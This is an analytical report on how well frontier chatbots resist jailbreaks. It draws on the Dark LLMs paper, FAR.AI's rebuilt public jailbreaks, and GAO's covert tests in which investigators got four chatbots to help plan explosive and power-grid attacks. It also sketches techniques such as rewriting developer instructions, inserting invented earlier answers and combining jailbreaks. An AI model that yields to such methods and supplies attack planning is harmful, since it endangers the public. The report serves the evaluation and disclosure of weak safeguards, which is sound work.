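Other models have done no better against specialists. Xander Davies leads a team that has tested safeguards with most of the leading developers. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk from around the time of GPT-5, he said the team had jailbroken every frontier model it tested, although the attacks had become significantly harder to develop.

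### Published jailbreaks that still work

The best-known evidence of jailbreaks left open comes from Ben-Gurion University in Israel. In May 2025, Fire, Elbazis and colleagues (2025), in *Dark LLMs*, took a method that someone had posted on Reddit more than seven months earlier and tried it on leading chatbots. Many were still vulnerable. The team then developed it into a universal jailbreak that worked on nearly every model they tested. ("Dark LLMs" are models that someone has built without safeguards or stripped of them.)

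Fire and colleagues reported their jailbreak findings directly to companies and through bounty programmes. Several companies did not reply. Others said that jailbreaks fell outside their bounty programmes and suggested another channel. The researchers call the response "underwhelming" and say that providers often fail to respond adequately even to well-documented flaws.

The paper is only a few pages long and is hard to use as a measurement. It does not name the models that failed or report how often the jailbreak worked on each, so readers cannot tell which company had not fixed the flaw. It describes the companies' replies without quoting them or naming who sent them. The universal jailbreak was new, so no company could have blocked it in advance, and only the original Reddit method supports the claim of a seven-month delay.

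The companies that pointed to their bounty rules probably described them correctly. Whether that reply was good enough depends on what happened in the other channel. Five months later, Barton-Cooper sent a report to xAI and got no answer, which suggests that at least one of these channels was still working badly.

Some of this has improved, with OpenAI's year-round biology programme and Anthropic's public channel for cyber jailbreaks. But Google would give a researcher reporting a jailbreak for money laundering or fraud, two of the subjects that worry Fire and colleagues, much the same answer today as it gave them in 2025. OpenAI would probably direct the researcher to a form.

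FAR.AI's test gives a better idea of which attacks still work. Timm and colleagues expected public jailbreak prompts to fail if copied word for word, because companies block prompts that circulate widely, so they rebuilt the ideas behind the prompts in new wording. The rebuilt versions worked hundreds of times on Gemini and Grok. Google and SpaceXAI may well have blocked the original prompts, but if so, they left much of the method usable. FAR.AI estimates that anyone could find the components of some of these jailbreaks with about fifteen minutes of searching.

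Published papers probably exaggerate how often old jailbreaks survive. A student who tries a year-old jailbreak on Claude and gets a refusal has no result to write up. If twenty students each tried one and only one succeeded, that student might publish a paper on the industry's failure to fix a known flaw. FAR.AI avoided part of this problem by reporting the attacks that failed as well as those that worked.

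Researchers could measure the delay properly by running a fixed set of published jailbreaks against each chatbot every month and recording when each jailbreak stopped working. FAR.AI plans to update its leaderboard with each major model release, which would come fairly close. But it also plans to revise the attacks as new techniques appear, so it would have to keep running the old ones too to show whether a company had improved.

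### Defences that other companies already run

Timm and colleagues argue from their results that some companies are neglecting known defences. They propose a Minimal Standard, under which no known or easily discovered version of the jailbreaks in their collection should reliably get dangerous help from a model. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro fall short of it. They say developers could meet the standard with methods that are already public and in use elsewhere: monitors that read the model's private reasoning, probes of its internal activity, filters on inputs and outputs, and training in the instruction hierarchy. They also advise developers to test combinations of jailbreaks, since two techniques that fail separately may succeed when combined.

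Anthropic deployed its Constitutional Classifiers with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and OpenAI deployed layered safeguards with ChatGPT agent that July. FAR.AI ran its test 14 months after the first deployment and 12 months after the second. These dates don't show that Google was 14 months behind Anthropic, because nobody gave Claude Opus 4 the same test in May 2025, and Timm and colleagues say that the early safeguards were much weaker than the current ones. Anthropic and OpenAI spent more than a year improving their safeguards, and a company that started today might need less time because it could learn from their published work.

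Davies attributes the improvement to investment in safeguards. Greater capability does not seem to explain it, since he found that capability accounted for less than a tenth of the variation in how well models resist jailbreaks (R² = 0.097).

A FAR.AI tester found ten universal jailbreaks in biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5. In the other four fields, the tester found a similar number or more on the newer model. A general improvement in Grok's resistance to jailbreaks should have helped in those fields too, so the most likely explanation is that SpaceXAI added a safeguard specifically for biology. That would mean the company knew how to protect a field but had not yet done so for chemical weapons or explosives.

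A company could find such weak spots by testing random combinations, without paying an expert. On Grok and Gemini, random combinations did best in nearly the same fields as the expert's combinations (a rank correlation of 0.93). SpaceXAI, for example, could learn this way that its cyber safeguards needed work.

Google's safeguards are harder to judge from outside, because a successful jailbreak doesn't show whether Google has no output classifier, has one with a lenient threshold, or runs one in the Gemini app but not in the API. Some of FAR.AI's techniques require the API because they rewrite the developer's instructions or insert invented earlier answers into the conversation. The app may therefore be better protected than the test suggests. Google has adopted research elsewhere, for example in Chrome's defences against prompt injection.

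Google may also have accepted more jailbreaks in exchange for fewer false refusals. Anthropic made the opposite choice with Claude Fable 5. FAR.AI ranks models only by how well they resist attack, so a chatbot that refused every chemistry question would rank very high. The student would need to know how many legitimate questions each product refuses before she could call Gemini's weaker protection a failure to use known defences. But a cost of $278 is hard to defend as a sensible balance, given how few harmless messages Anthropic's 2026 classifiers refused.

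### Covert tests by the GAO

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which conducts investigations for Congress, tested the public versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok in spring 2026. Without telling the companies, its investigators used the chatbots to plan attacks on American targets. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released on 18 November 2026, reports that they got usable information from all four.

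GAO investigators randomly assigned two chatbots to help plan a mass-casualty attack with an explosive device and two to help plan an attack on the electrical grid, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026). Safeguards on all four products refused requests, removed information or suspended an account. The investigators got past them with common techniques and needed less than 12 hours for each chatbot. They then checked the plans through research, site visits and conversations with experts. GAO has kept the prompts secret and has not said which chatbot produced which plan.

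Claude and ChatGPT failed this test even though their newer models had perfect scores in FAR.AI's test. The investigators used earlier versions and could change their approach after each refusal. Their target was also easier, because FAR.AI counted a jailbreak only if it worked on at least three-quarters of the requests in a field, while a person planning one attack needs answers only about that attack.

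GAO's and OpenAI's accounts of the tests differ sharply in emphasis. Kevin Walsh, who worked on the study for GAO, said one company, which he did not name, had reviewed more than 300 prompts and found that about a third got harmless answers, a third got refusals and the rest got something safer than the investigators had asked for (FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026)). OpenAI reviewed 325 responses from the tests and said that three, or less than 1%, fell short of its policies. An attacker can ignore the refusals and use those three answers. Walsh thought the safeguards had failed because the investigators got what they wanted.

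OpenAI also complained that the report does not always separate what ChatGPT supplied from what the investigators added. The objection is reasonable, since the investigators used outside sources and their own experience to put the plans together. GAO answered that it had explained this in its methodology and that ChatGPT had ultimately given information someone could use in an attack.

The test results cannot be used to rank the companies. GAO tested each chatbot on one scenario and agreed with Anthropic that there were too few trials for statistical significance. A single success against each of two chatbots would look the same even if one's safeguards failed nine times in ten and the other's failed one time in three.

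GAO's test also gives some evidence about monitoring, which FAR.AI's prices leave out. One company suspended an investigator's account, but only after the testing had ended. Two others removed parts of the chat histories, and GAO could not tell whether they did so for safety or by mistake, according to IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026). A real attacker would already have copied the answers. SpaceXAI partly explained Grok's results by saying that it moderates paid American accounts, like the ones GAO used, less strictly than free or foreign ones because they carry less risk, but a terrorist could also buy such an account.

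Even when a government office reports a weakness, a company may lack the details it needs to fix it. Anthropic asked GAO for more information so it could reproduce the results and perhaps strengthen its safeguards (Scripps News' *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report*). OpenAI evidently had the prompts used on its own product, because it reran them on a newer model.

### Whether the answers would help an attacker

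In GAO's tests, chatbots that broke their rules sometimes gave bad advice. One proposed the wrong date for an event, and others supplied inaccurate maps or overlooked walls. GAO nonetheless judged the plans largely viable, though it did not test every instruction or claim that an attack would succeed.

GAO says the chatbots provided speed rather than new information, assembling in hours what might otherwise take weeks or months. Anthropic replied that GAO had never measured how long the work takes without a chatbot. GAO agreed that such a comparison would be useful but said it was outside the scope of the investigation. The figure of weeks or months is therefore GAO's estimate, and the actual advantage to an attacker could be much smaller, or larger for someone with no research experience.

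FAR.AI's results have a similar weakness. Timm and colleagues checked that the answers were detailed and relevant, but not that they were correct. They based their marking scheme on answers from a jailbroken DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open model, so an answer could earn marks for repeating DeepSeek's mistakes. An attacker who could jailbreak DeepSeek could also have got much of the same material from it without using Grok. Some of the cyber jailbreaks might therefore rate as low as zero on Anthropic's draft scale, which gives a jailbreak no credit for help that existing tools already provide.

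Jailbreaks used to make a model's answers worse, which gave companies some protection. Claude Opus 4, for example, lost accuracy on disguised science questions. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) re-examined this loss using jailbreaks from work with the British and American government institutes. According to Timm and colleagues' summary, it found that the loss disappears as models become more capable. Jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 Sol also appeared to leave its hacking ability intact. Companies probably can't count on jailbreaks continuing to make a model's answers too inaccurate to be useful.

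### How quickly a result goes out of date

OpenAI changed GPT-5.6 Sol about three weeks after FAR.AI tested it. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) records that paying ChatGPT users began to get an updated version on 6 August, while Codex users stayed on the July version. The name GPT-5.6 Sol then covered two different models. FAR.AI's result of zero may still have held for both, but someone would have had to test the new version to find out.

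GAO's results were at least five months old when the public saw them. All four companies said their products had improved in the meantime. OpenAI offered the most evidence. It gave GPT-6 Astra the prompts that had produced the 325 responses, and the model generally refused more often or gave safer answers. It also refused the prompts behind the three responses that had broken OpenAI's policies.

This is weaker than it sounds, because the investigators wrote those prompts to get past an older model, and nobody rephrased the ones Astra refused, as an investigator would have done. Gemini 2.5 also resisted most of Google's old attacks, but the best new one nearly always succeeded. GAO could check the companies' claims itself by giving its investigators another 12 hours with each current product.
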